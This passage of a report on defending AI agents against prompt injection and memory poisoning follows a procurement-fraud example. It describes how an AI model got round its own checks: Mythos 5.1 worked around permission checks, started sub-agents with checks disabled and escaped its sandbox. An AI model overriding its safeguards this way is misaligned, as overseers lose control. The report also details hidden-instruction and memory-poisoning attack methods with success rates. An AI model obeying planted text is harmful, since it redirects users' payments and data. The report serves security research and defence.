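Either the agent's runtime or a gateway, a separate program that passes requests from the agent to its tools, can enforce the same permission rules. The runtime has access to the user's request, earlier tool results and every tool call, including calls to tools built into the agent. Shi and colleagues offer both versions of Progent and warn that the gateway version misses calls to built-in tools. The gateway version is easier to install, though, because it doesn't require changes to the agent's code.

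If permissions are enforced in the runtime, the agent may be able to interfere with the enforcement. While monitoring its staff's use of Claude Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, Anthropic found the model working around broken permission checks and, very rarely, starting sub-agents with the checks switched off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the model's monitored outputs, and the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own. Even so, the checks failed Anderson's test, because the program they were meant to restrain could get around them. A gateway on another machine, with settings the agent cannot reach, is much harder to disable.

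Both can miss actions that never appear as tool calls. *ActPlane* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that writes a script and runs it later. The check approves running the script, but the script saves a change to the company's code, which the rules may forbid. If the procurement agent could run scripts, one of them might contact the payment system directly. The company can prevent this by keeping the payment credential only in the gateway. A script that bypasses the gateway then cannot log in, so the gateway meets the condition that the system always invokes it.

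A gateway may have little information about why the agent is making a request. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) tests one that compares risky actions with the user's words. For example, the agent can delete something or edit a scheduled payment only if the user's request contains a matching word. This should stop a hijacked agent from moving money when the manager asked only for a summary of the inbox. It would not stop the steel fraud, because the manager did ask the agent to pay.

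That paper's measure of success also favors the gateway. The paper replays the benchmark's own attack calls and counts an attack as blocked if the gateway refuses at least one of them. The attacker might have reached the same goal through other calls, and a replay cannot show how a live agent would react to a refusal.

### The service that owns the data

The payment system is the last piece of software before the money moves. It receives the amount, the account and a token that identifies the finance manager and the agent. It also has its own records of which bank accounts belong to the steel supplier and who confirmed them. The thief's account isn't among them, so the system refuses the payment, however persuasive the email was and whether or not the gateway was working. It would also refuse if an employee typed in the wrong account.

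Of the seven places, this one comes closest to a reference monitor. A payment system is a large program, but the code that compares two account numbers is only a few lines and short enough to test fully. The agent must not be able to add accounts to the confirmed list, or hidden text could make it add an account and then pay it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend hard constraints at this level. They describe a customer support agent that relies on permissions checked at start-up, so an attacker who compromises its scheduling tool can use account-management functions that should require a new check for each request.

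This layer has two weaknesses. First, the payment system has no access to the manager's request. If hidden text led the agent to pay a genuine invoice three weeks early, to the correct account, the system would not flag the payment. Only a check with access to the request could catch that. Second, the layer works only if someone has built the necessary check. Instagram lacked a comparison of email addresses that belonged in this layer. When a company rents software that doesn't let it add such checks, the gateway is the next best place for them.

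### The operating system and the sandbox

A sandbox is an environment in which the operating system limits which files a program can open, which other programs it can start and which network addresses it can reach. These limits apply to everything that runs inside the sandbox, including the scripts that tool-call checks miss. But they offer almost no protection for the steel payment, because the agent is allowed to contact the payment system and the account number travels inside an encrypted connection, which the sandbox can't read.

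A sandbox is much better at stopping attacks on the agent's own machine. CAISI added a task to AgentDojo in which hidden text tells the agent to download and run a program from an untrusted address. The attack often succeeded, and it could give the attacker control of the user's computer. A sandbox that allows connections only to the inbox, the contracts and the payment system would block the download. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also want agents isolated and denied write access to logs, so that a hijacked agent cannot erase the evidence.

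Sandbox rules are usually fixed in advance and apply to files and connections, whereas a company's policy covers actions such as paying or publishing. When a sandbox refuses something, the agent often gets an error that doesn't explain why, so it cannot choose a permitted alternative. *ActPlane* tries to fix this by letting the agent write rules for each task that the operating system enforces. This approach needs to prevent a hijacked agent from loosening the rules it wrote.

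Sandboxes can also fail. During external testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its sandbox and read files outside it, an incident that Anthropic rated as low severity. The agents in the AISI test didn't have to escape their sandbox, because it allowed internet access.

### Human approval

A person approving a payment can use knowledge that the software lacks. The finance manager may remember that the steel supplier has used the same bank for ten years, or can phone a contact at the supplier. But if the approval screen reads "Pay $40,000 to the steel supplier?", the manager will probably click yes, because they asked for that payment a minute earlier. For the manager to spot the problem, the screen would have to show that the account is new and came from an email.

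The payment system, rather than the model, should produce the approval screen from the actual request and show every argument, because an attacker can make the model hide what it is doing. In the Gray Swan competition, nearly every scenario required the attacker to conceal the attack as well as carry it out. In one, the agent marked an urgent email about a contract deadline as read, left it out of its summary and gave the user an otherwise normal report. Dziemian and colleagues note that users could in principle find such an attack in the log of tool calls, but that these logs are too long and complex to inspect in practice.

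The usual objection to human approval is fatigue: people who confirm dozens of harmless requests a day stop reading them, which makes the control ineffective. On the 108 longer tasks, Sapien blocked 233 actions, or about two per task. If each had gone to the user, most of the interruptions would have been unnecessary, because the agent found a permitted way forward within one retry 84% of the time. Tiffany and colleagues therefore return refusals to the agent instead of the user.

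Companies can reduce fatigue further by asking for approval only on decisions that matter. Only 6% of Progent's rule changes would have given the agent wider permissions and so needed approval. The manufacturer could ask for approval when someone adds or changes a supplier's bank account, which is rare, instead of at every payment. Fatigue also does less damage if the rules are already tight, because approval is then not the agent's only protection. In Progent's tests, even a user who approved everything let few attacks through.

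For high-stakes actions, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend requiring several agents to agree before a person approves. A second agent might catch the first one's accidental error, but if both read an email with malicious instructions hidden in it, the instructions could fool both.

### Judgement or fixed rules?

The argument for defending the model itself is that many attacks can be recognized only in context. About 82% of the attacks that Sapien failed to exclude on AgentDojo, and 84% on Toolathlon, depended on the meaning of text. In one Toolathlon task, the agent compiles interview feedback into a file, and the attacker wants it to turn a rejection into a strong recommendation to hire. The agent has to write to that file, and no rule about tools or arguments can distinguish an honest summary from a false one, but a model that understands the feedback can. In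 an example from guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an employee asks an agent to install a security patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". A good model might question why a patch requires deleting logs, though a check on the employee's permissions would prevent the deletion more reliably.

The case for enforcing permissions outside the model is that an attacker cannot get past those checks with persuasive wording. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the twelve defences they tested by finding better wording, but wording has no effect on a comparison of two account numbers. A model that refuses a malicious request may accept a reworded one later. Fixed rules can be incomplete, but once someone closes a gap, it stays closed however the attacker phrases the next email.

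These arguments apply to different questions. Software can look up whether the agent may send money to an account, but whether a summary is fair has no definite answer. The two approaches also work well together. In AgentDojo, 6.8% of attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 alone, and 0.5% succeeded when Progent was added. Those were standard attacks, and both rates would probably be higher against an attacker who adapts, but most of the increase would come from the model.

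The strongest practical objection to rules is that they take a lot of work to write. A general-purpose assistant might have hundreds of tools and a huge variety of tasks, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* calls writing policies by hand error-prone. Progent and Sapien instead use a language model to write the rules for each task. This brings back some uncertainty, because the model can misjudge what the task needs. One Sapien rule required the name "London Luxury Hotel", as in the user's request, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury", so the agent could not finish. Writing the rules also took 43 to 100 seconds per task on AgentDojo, often longer than the task itself.

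An agent with one job needs far fewer rules. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) used a single page of written policy for each AgentDojo setting, which software turned into fixed rules once, in advance. Three of the conditions in those rules differed from the written policy, so somebody still has to check the translation. For the procurement agent, this work might take a finance manager and a developer a few days, which is reasonable for a system that can spend the company's money.

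### Which checks belong where

If the manufacturer could add only one check, it should make the payment system refuse any account that a finance manager has not confirmed. The payment system should also enforce limits on amounts and check that the person named in the token may approve payments. Similarly, the contract database should decide who can change a contract record.

The gateway should hold the credentials, so that nothing reaches a tool without passing through it. It should also enforce rules that apply to every agent in the company, such as which tools they may use, and limits that a rented service cannot enforce itself. Rules that depend on the task belong in the runtime, which has access to the user's request and a record of what the agent has done so far. For instance, the runtime could allow one payment after the agent has fetched the contract, and none if the user asked only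 for a summary. The agent may find a way around the runtime, so any limit that protects money should also be enforced elsewhere.

The sandbox should limit which files, programs and network addresses the agent can use, and it needs to be strict if the agent can run code. People should approve changes to the confirmed accounts and any payment that is unusual or hard to reverse, after checking with the supplier through a phone number already on file. Classifiers can help stop crude attacks early and alert the security team to a thief who keeps trying. The model should be trained and instructed to question odd requests, but the company should never rely on the model's refusal alone to stop a payment.

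This arrangement protects the bank account because the company has a correct value to compare it with. It is less effective against an email that gives one supplier another supplier's prices, because the recipient may be on an approved list and the tool permitted. To stop that email, the system has to track where the prices came from.

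## Can tracking the origin of data stop a permitted action from being misused?

The procurement agent is allowed to pay suppliers, so a permission check approves the payment whether the bank account came from the company's records or from a thief's email. With information flow control, the runtime labels each piece of data with its origin and permitted readers, carries the labels along as the agent works, and checks them before any sensitive action. In tests this has stopped almost every attack, but the agents also completed noticeably fewer tasks.

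### How labels combine

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, links the idea to a 1976 paper by Dorothy Denning on how information may move between security classes. Agents mostly use two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a confidentiality label lists the people who may read it.

When software derives a value z from two others, x and y, the new value gets a label at least as strict as both. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, write the rule like this:

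ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

Here ℓ means "the label of", and ⊔ is the join. For integrity, T ⊔ T = T but T ⊔ U = U, so one untrusted input makes the whole result untrusted. For reader lists, the join keeps only the people who appear on both lists.

A company can then require that untrusted data never determine a sensitive action. For a payment, the decision to pay and every detail of the payment must be trusted. The table applies this rule to the steel fraud but omits for now the manager's condition that the invoice match the contract.

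| Part of the payment | Where it came from | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to pay | Finance manager's request | T |
| Supplier's name | Finance manager's request | T |
| Amount | Contract database | T |
| Bank account | Email to the purchasing inbox | U |

The join of the four labels is T ⊔ T ⊔ T ⊔ U = U, so the runtime refuses the payment. If the account comes from the company's confirmed list instead, all four labels are T and the payment goes through. The check doesn't depend on detecting fraud, so it would also refuse a genuine change of bank that arrived by email, and somebody would have to confirm the new account.

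Reader lists can stop the agent from leaking one supplier's prices to another. Suppose the company's staff and the steel supplier may read the steel contract, while the staff and a copper supplier may read an email thread. If the agent drafts a reply using both, only people on both lists may read it, which here means the staff. The runtime therefore refuses to send the draft to the copper supplier.

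Tracking the origin of data through a language model is hard because nobody can reliably tell which words in the input shaped a particular output. The cautious assumption is that all of them did. Under that assumption, once the agent has read one supplier email, everything it outputs afterwards has to be treated as untrusted, including a payment to the correct account.

The usual workaround is to keep untrusted text away from the model that makes the plan. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools, and the privileged model refers to its answers only by name, without reading them.

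### CaMeL: write the program first

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, fixes a flaw in that pattern. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to send Bob a document, using the email address in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address, and hidden text there can make it return the attacker's address, so that the assistant follows the correct plan but sends the document to the attacker.

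CaMeL's privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. For the steel invoice, the program might look like this:

```
email = find_latest_invoice("steel supplier")
total = ask_quarantined_model("total due", email)
account = ask_quarantined_model("bank account", email)
contract = get_contract("steel supplier")
if total == contract.price:
    approve_payment("steel supplier", contract.price, account)
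```

A special interpreter then runs the program one step at a time:

1. It calls the inbox tool and labels the email with its source and its permitted readers.
2. It passes the email to the quarantined model, which returns a value in a fixed format, such as a number.
3. It gives that value the email's label, because the value came from the email.
4. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, a small function that looks at the tool, the arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

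Hidden text in the email cannot add a line to the program, because the privileged model wrote the program before anything opened the email. The text can still change the value of "account". But that value carries the email's label, so the payment policy blocks the payment or requires the manager's approval.

The privileged model needs a description of what each tool's output will look like, because it writes the program that processes the results before those results exist. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, reports that AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions lack this information. The researchers had to add it before the agents could do reasonably well, and they consider this a modest, one-time job for each set of tools.

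### FIDES: hide the text, keep the loop

Microsoft's FIDES keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses each step after the previous one finishes. It puts the labels inside the planner, the part of the runtime that handles messages between the model and the tools (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*).

When the inbox tool returns the steel supplier's email, the planner compares the email's label with the conversation's. The email is less trusted, so the planner stores its text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool or ask a quarantined model about it. It can also read the text itself, but this makes the conversation untrusted, and the planner will then block any payment the model requests.

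FIDES can also handle the manager's condition. The planner can restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no, and record that restriction in the label. A policy may then accept the answer even though it came from untrusted text, because an attacker controls only one bit of information. The agent could ask whether the invoice matches the contract and, if the answer is yes, pay the contract price to the confirmed account. A thief could still cause a false yes, but the money would go to the real supplier.

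### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, the benchmark that CAISI also used. The original version, described in *AgentDojo* (2024), has 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases. The attacker's text is placed where outside content would normally appear, such as in the body of an email. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that after each run, code rather than a model checks the simulated accounts to see whether the user's task, the attacker's task or both succeeded.

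Costa and colleagues ran three agents on GPT-4o: an ordinary one, the same agent with labels and policy checks, and FIDES with policy checks. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

| Setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with labels and checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
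| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

AgentDojo recorded 152 successful attacks against the ordinary agent and three against the agent with FIDES and its checks. Costa and colleagues inspected those three and judged that none was a real breach.

Hiding the text therefore let the agent complete some of the tasks it had failed with labels alone, except in travel, where it could already use most tools safely after reading untrusted text. Many of the remaining failures were intended. Several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as scheduling a payment, which FIDES is designed to block. Other failures were the model's own mistakes, such as confusing variable names. A stronger model, OpenAI's o1, raised the travel score from 41% to 68%.

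CaMeL's results vary more. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) quotes its published figures for GPT-4o as 53.6% of tasks completed and no successful attacks. In that paper's own runs, the undefended agent completed 83.0%. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites a 67% completion rate for CaMeL but doesn't name the model. Completion rates in later reruns were lower. CaMeL completed 49 of 97 tasks (50.5%) with Claude Haiku 4.5 in *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) and 29 of 97 (29.9%) in *SecureClaw* (2026), where again none of the 629 attacks succeeded. *SecureClaw* tested an adapted version of CaMeL, which may account for part of the low score.

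Strict policies seem to cause a large share of CaMeL's task failures. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with GPT-5.2. It succeeded in 32 of 48 runs with its policies off and 18 of 48 with them on.

These designs also cost more to run. Tallam and Miller say that splitting the work between two models roughly doubles the number of model calls in CaMeL, and warn that a task involving ten emails could take more than ten seconds. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that the planning model accounted for most of the cost, because it has to write long plans that cover every screen the agent might meet. FIDES needs extra turns whenever the planner consults the quarantined model. Costa and colleagues had not optimised FIDES and suggest combining several questions into one.

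### Is the guarantee worth the lost tasks?

A company that considered only AgentDojo scores might choose a filter instead. Bhagwatkar and colleagues built one that uses a language model to remove suspicious instructions from tool results. With GPT-4o, no attacks succeeded and the agent completed 74.1% of its tasks, a higher rate than CaMeL's published figure.

But AgentDojo's attacks are fixed texts, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues themselves conclude that these attacks are too weak. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite the attacks after each failure. One detector had blocked every standard attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the rewritten ones succeeded. Rewording an email doesn't change the label that CaMeL or FIDES relies on. That is the main reason to accept a lower score from either system, at least for an agent that can spend money.

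Microsoft's researchers also object to how these comparisons count lost tasks. They argue that an ordinary agent would have to ask a person before each consequential action, so agents should be compared on how much they can do without asking. When Kolluri and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's o3-mini, the ordinary agent needed about 48 approvals across the tasks it completed, and FIDES needed about 19. When nobody was available to approve actions, the ordinary agent completed 24.3% of tasks and FIDES completed 50.1%.

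Prudentia, their successor to FIDES, reached 59.1%. It gives the model the labels and policies so that the model can take them into account when planning. It can also ask the user to endorse untrusted data, which is then treated as trusted. If a colleague's email lists ten jobs, the user approves the email once instead of ten separate actions.

This reply is persuasive for a company that would otherwise require all those approvals. It is weaker for one that lets its agent act freely and relies on the model to resist attacks, because that company would lose tasks without saving any approvals. Endorsement also means that one careless click can make malicious data trusted, as when a finance manager endorses an invoice email without noticing that it contains a thief's new bank account.

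### False content that follows the rules

Garby and colleagues tested an agent whose model can write endorsements into its program before it reads any outside data. On the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, the agent succeeded in 36 of 48 runs, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Across three models, only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. Both were on the same task, in which the user asks the agent to make the payment described in a text file. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request.

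In that case, no label can separate the false request from a real one, because the user told the agent to obey the file and the two requests look the same. Blocking the false request means refusing the whole task, which is what happened when Garby and colleagues removed endorsement. CaMeL's designers met the same attack in their tests and consider it outside the threats CaMeL is meant to stop. The manufacturer should therefore avoid giving such instructions. These systems can protect a task like "pay the steel invoice to our confirmed account", but not "pay whatever the email asks".

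The quarantined model can also be manipulated. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email with hidden instructions to produce an empty summary. The agent may still send that summary to the user's colleague if the policy allows untrusted text in the body of a message. A stricter policy would prevent this, but it would also stop the agent from sending any summaries of outside email.

An attacker can also use false data to choose between steps that the plan already allows. Suppose the procurement agent plans to renew the steel contract, or to place a rush order elsewhere if the supplier's web page shows a shortage. A false shortage notice would trigger the rush order without giving the agent any instruction. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) studied such attacks on agents that use websites. The attacks succeeded 87.8%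 of the time against a CaMeL-style agent and 90.5% of the time against an ordinary one.

The paper's remedy, COBRA, sets limits on each branch in advance, such as which destinations and values it may use. The rush order could then go only to an approved supplier and only up to a fixed amount. The false notice might still cause an unnecessary order, but the attacker could not choose who received the money. In the paper's tests, no attack succeeded, and the agent kept 97% of its usefulness on tasks without an attack.

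### Wrong labels and missing rules

The guarantees hold only if the labels are right. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes an extension to GitHub's MCP server that labels files from private code repositories as trusted and files from public ones as untrusted. This is a sensible default, but it fails if an employee copies text from a stranger's bug report into a private file, because the agent would treat that text as trusted.

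Software can also lose track of a label. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter treated an untrusted value as trusted once a program had inserted it into a longer string. They also found a subtler problem in programs that branch on a secret. CaMeL changes a variable's label if the branch taken alters the variable, but not if it leaves the variable unchanged, so an attacker can learn something about the secret from the unchanged value. Their own system has a computer-checked proof that its interpreter propagates labels correctly. The proof assumes that developers label the sources correctly and put checks on the sensitive tools. An endorsement still overrides the integrity check.

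FIDES gives a narrower guarantee for secrets. It stops the agent from copying secret data into a place where an attacker can read it, but the agent can still reveal information through its choice of actions. For example, if the agent emails a supplier only when the company's bank balance is low, a supplier who receives the email can infer that the balance is low. Costa and colleagues accept this because a stricter rule would forbid almost any outgoing action after the agent had read a secret.

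Someone also has to write the policies. CaMeL's designers, in a passage Willison quotes, say they have not solved prompt injection and name this work as one of the main burdens on users. Tallam and Miller warn that a company with hundreds of tools could end up with inconsistent and duplicated rules. They suggest full checks only for actions that are hard to reverse or visible outside the company, and lighter checks for the rest.

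Some useful rules concern the order of steps. CaMeL's policies can't easily express these rules because they check one tool call at a time, so Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole program before it runs. For the procurement agent, their checker could reject any plan that pays before fetching the contract. In a test with a simulated security team, it caught all seven unsafe plans the researchers had written, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had chosen most of the plans to break rules that CaMeL cannot express, so the test shows that the checker works but gives little evidence of how often agents write such plans.

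### From prototypes to products

Microsoft began shipping FIDES to developers on May 20, 2026, as an experimental part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) demonstrates FIDES on an agent that sorts bug reports. One report contains hidden instructions to read a file of passwords and post them as a public comment. The agent is allowed to read the file, but its contents are labeled private, so the framework blocks the comment or holds it for a person's approval. GitHub's command-line coding agent, Copilot CLI, also has an experimental version that enforces policies for selected tools.

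The Agent Framework treats a tool as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label it. This makes the system easy to adopt because existing tools keep working, but it goes against Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to refuse anything not explicitly permitted. Microsoft is asking developers whether unlabelled tools should be untrusted instead, which would be the better default for a company whose agent reads email from outside.

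The default matters most for data that the agent saves. In the formal model behind FIDES, whatever a tool writes to storage keeps its label, so a note based on an untrusted email would still be untrusted when the agent read it back. But this requires storage with a place for the label, and the manufacturer's supplier notes don't record where each entry came from. If the agent saves the thief's bank details there in March, the label is lost. In June an unlabelled memory tool returns the details as trusted data by default, and the payment passes the check.

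## How does poisoned data enter an agent's memory and change later actions?

The steel fraud depends on the procurement agent's runtime doing two routine jobs: saving the thief's bank details in March and putting them back into the model's input in June. In many tests on 2026 models, attackers got a false memory saved more than 90% of the time. The saved memory then changed the agent's actions anywhere from never to nearly always, depending on the model, the memory software and how closely the later task matched the planted text.

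### What agents store and how they find it

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's long-term memory into facts, records of past tasks, and procedures. Many agents can also search a store of documents, which an attacker can poison in much the same way as the agent's memory.

| Kind of memory | Example for the procurement agent | What writes it | How it reaches the model |
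|---|---|---|---|
| Saved facts | The steel supplier's bank account | The model calls a memory tool, or separate software picks out facts after the session | The runtime adds all the facts, or those that fit the request |
| Past task records | How the agent handled last month's steel invoice | The runtime saves the request, the steps and the outcome | The runtime fetches records of similar requests as examples to follow |
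| Searchable documents | Contracts and price lists | Staff or software add files | A search returns the passages closest in meaning to the request |
| Instruction files | A procedure for month-end payments | A developer writes the file, or the agent turns a finished task into one | The runtime loads the file when a task matches it |

A false entry does the most harm in an instruction file, because the agent carries out the file's steps. Hermes, an open-source agent, also revises its own procedures. It treats every step that ran without an error as confirmed, so each revision can build on a step that an attacker planted.

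Dash and colleagues describe four ways a write can start, and an attacker can use each of them:

- Text in the input tells the agent to remember something. An attacker can put such a command in a web page.
- The agent's standing instructions tell it to save anything relevant. A false statement that sounds like company policy may qualify without containing any command.
- The runtime condenses a long conversation into a summary. An attacker can repeat a claim in several documents so that the summary treats it as important.
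- The agent turns a task it has just finished into a reusable procedure. If an attacker has slipped a harmful step into the task, the procedure will include it.

Most memory systems use embeddings to find relevant entries later. An embedding is a list of numbers that a small model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The runtime computes the embedding of the new request and fetches the stored entries with the closest embeddings. Hermes instead loads a snapshot of its memory at the start of each session, and OpenClaw, another open-source agent, searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool.

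### Two equations for memory

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for memory poisoning, describe all of these systems with two equations:

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- t is the number of the session. Each session handles one task.
- Mₜ is everything in memory after session t, and Mₜ₋₁ is what the previous session left there. M₀, the starting memory, is empty.
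- τₜ (tau) is the full record of session t, made up of the user's request, every tool call with its result, and the final answer.
- U is the update, meaning whatever the memory software does to turn that record into stored entries. It might extract facts or merge old notes.
- xₜ is the user's request in session t.
- ρ (rho) is retrieval, the method the software uses to pick entries that suit the request.
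- cₜ is the text it picks, which the runtime puts into the model's input with the request.

Each session therefore reads what earlier sessions left, does its task, and then writes.

The attacker controls one tool result in one session, t₀. If o is the genuine result, the agent receives o ∥ p, which is o followed directly by the attacker's text, p. In the steel fraud, o is the visible email, p is the hidden instruction and t₀ is the session in March. Because τ includes tool results, p enters the update without further action by the attacker. The function ψ (psi) equals 1 if the agent carries out the attacker's goal in a session and 0 if it doesn't. For the June session, ψ is 1 if the agent pays the thief.

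As in the previous section, the bank account loses its label during the update. If U saves only the account number, ρ cannot return its origin in June.

### Writing, retrieval and action

A poisoned memory causes harm only if the agent saves it, a later session retrieves it, and the model then acts on it. Suppose these happen with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6. The chance that any one later session goes wrong is

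0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.27

If ten later sessions were independent of each other, the chance that at least one went wrong would be

1 − (1 − 0.27)¹⁰ ≈ 0.96

This figure is too high, because the agent saves the note only once. If the save fails in March, all ten later sessions are safe together. Treating only retrieval and action as independent gives

0.9 × (1 − (1 − 0.5 × 0.6)¹⁰) ≈ 0.87

and no number of sessions could push the result above 0.9.

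Retrieval and action may not be independent across sessions either. Yang and colleagues tested Letta, an open-source memory system, with attack text they had not tuned. The agent carried out the attacker's goal in 15.3% of later tasks. Every run had at least two later tasks, so if outcomes were independent, the attack would have succeeded at least once in at least 28% of runs. It did so in only 16.7%, because its successes were concentrated in a few runs where it worked repeatedly.

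One session can also change the attack's chance of success in later ones. Once the procurement agent has paid the false account, its record of that payment makes the account look established. But the real supplier may complain about the missing money, and somebody may then correct the notes. The success rate per session is therefore a poor guide to a company's yearly losses.

### From database access to ordinary messages

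The earliest attack on agent memory, *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), assumed that the attacker could add a few records directly to the agent's memory or document store. Each record contained a trigger, a short phrase that the attacker also needed to get into a later request. A program looked for a phrase that would move the embedding of any request containing it into a region far from normal requests. The agent would then retrieve the planted records when a request contained the phrase, and rarely otherwise.

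Chen and colleagues tried this on a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a health-records agent, poisoning fewer than 0.1% of the entries. The agents retrieved the planted records 82% of the time, and the whole attack succeeded 63% of the time, although the abstract gives an average success rate of over 80%. Performance on normal requests fell by less than 1%, so ordinary quality checks would probably have missed the change.

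*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs no database access. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent that saves past requests and its reasoning in a memory shared by all users. In the medical example, the attacker asks about one patient and adds a claim that this patient's data is now filed under another patient's number. The agent uses the claim in its reasoning and saves the record. The attacker then repeats the request with less of the added claim each time, until memory contains normal-looking requests paired with wrong reasoning. When somebody later asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves these records as examples and looks up the wrong patient.

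The attacker got agents to save malicious records 98.2% of the time and to produce the intended reasoning 76.8% of the time, across agents for online shopping, health records and exam questions running on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The attack depends on shared memory, which Dong and colleagues consider common. The procurement agent also has shared memory, since buyers and finance managers use the same supplier notes. A buyer who isn't allowed to change a contract could still try to alter what the agent recalls about it.

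Newer memory systems are harder to poison this way because a language model extracts and rewrites only what seems worth keeping. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) measured how much this weakens the older attacks. The table shows how often each attack changed a personal assistant's answers with plain storage and with three selective systems.

| Attack | Plain storage | A-Mem | LangMem | Mem0 |
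|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison (2024) | 72% | 31% | 2% | 2% |
| Dong and colleagues (2025) | 45% | 26% | 3% | 3% |
| Wang and colleagues (May 2026) | 99% | 89% | 83% | 95% |

The extracting model often dropped AgentPoison's trigger as noise, saved it separately from the malicious content, or reworded it so that later requests no longer matched. It also dropped steps when saving long chains of reasoning. Wang and colleagues designed their attack to avoid these failures. It joins the trigger and the false claim in one statement that makes no sense if either is missing. The trigger also resembles a proper name, because models that rewrite text usually leave names unchanged.

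Each test agent started with 2,000 harmless entries, and the attacker added one poisoned entry in a single message. The attack succeeded between 77% and 95% of the time on the three selective systems, across personal, medical and financial agents. After 40 rounds of harmless conversation, during which the software merged, updated or deleted entries, the attack still succeeded at least 90% of the time.

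Wang and colleagues then tried the attack on Hermes through its normal chat window. It succeeded every time with three of the seven models they tested, 71% of the time with GPT-5.4 and 12% with Claude Opus 4.6. In an earlier test, where separate software wrote the memory and Opus only answered from it, the attack succeeded against Opus 88% of the time. In Hermes the model also decides what to save, and Opus saved the poisoned entry in only 20% of attempts. The two tests used different software, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model can usually avoid saving a suspicious claim and still rely on the same claim once it is in memory.

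These rates apply only to requests that contain the trigger, which the attacker must get into the request, for example by hiding it in a document the user will ask about. Without a trigger, the selective systems saved the false claim in 87% to 100% of attempts, but the test questions never retrieved it as the top result. In the steel fraud, the supplier's own name is the trigger, because the procurement agent's runtime adds the supplier's notes whenever that supplier comes up. Wang and colleagues mainly measured what agents answered, and leave open how poisoned memories affect long tasks that use many tools.

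### Memories that wait for the right task

An outside attacker usually cannot chat with a company's agent or choose the words of a later request. In *Hidden in Memory* (May 2026), Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues studied an attacker who could do neither. The attacker controls only a document that the user asks the assistant to read, such as a web page or an email. The document contains text meant to make the assistant save a false memory about the user. The memory is a "sleeper" because it has no effect until a relevant task comes up.

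The researchers paired documents from 15 sources, including news articles, legal filings and computer code, with false memories that an attacker might want to plant. Of the 700 pairs, 500 were meant to change how the assistant talks or what it recommends, and 200 were meant to change what it does with tools. One language model wrote reusable attack templates, and another explained why attempts failed so that the next version could be improved. The table shows how often six models, or the software managing their memory, saved the false memory. The last column shows how often the models acted on a planted memory about tool use once they had retrieved it in a later, related task.

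| Model | Conversation goals, model saves | Conversation goals, separate manager saves | Tool goals, model saves | Tool goals, separate manager saves | Acted on it in a related task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% | 82% |
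| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% | 60% |

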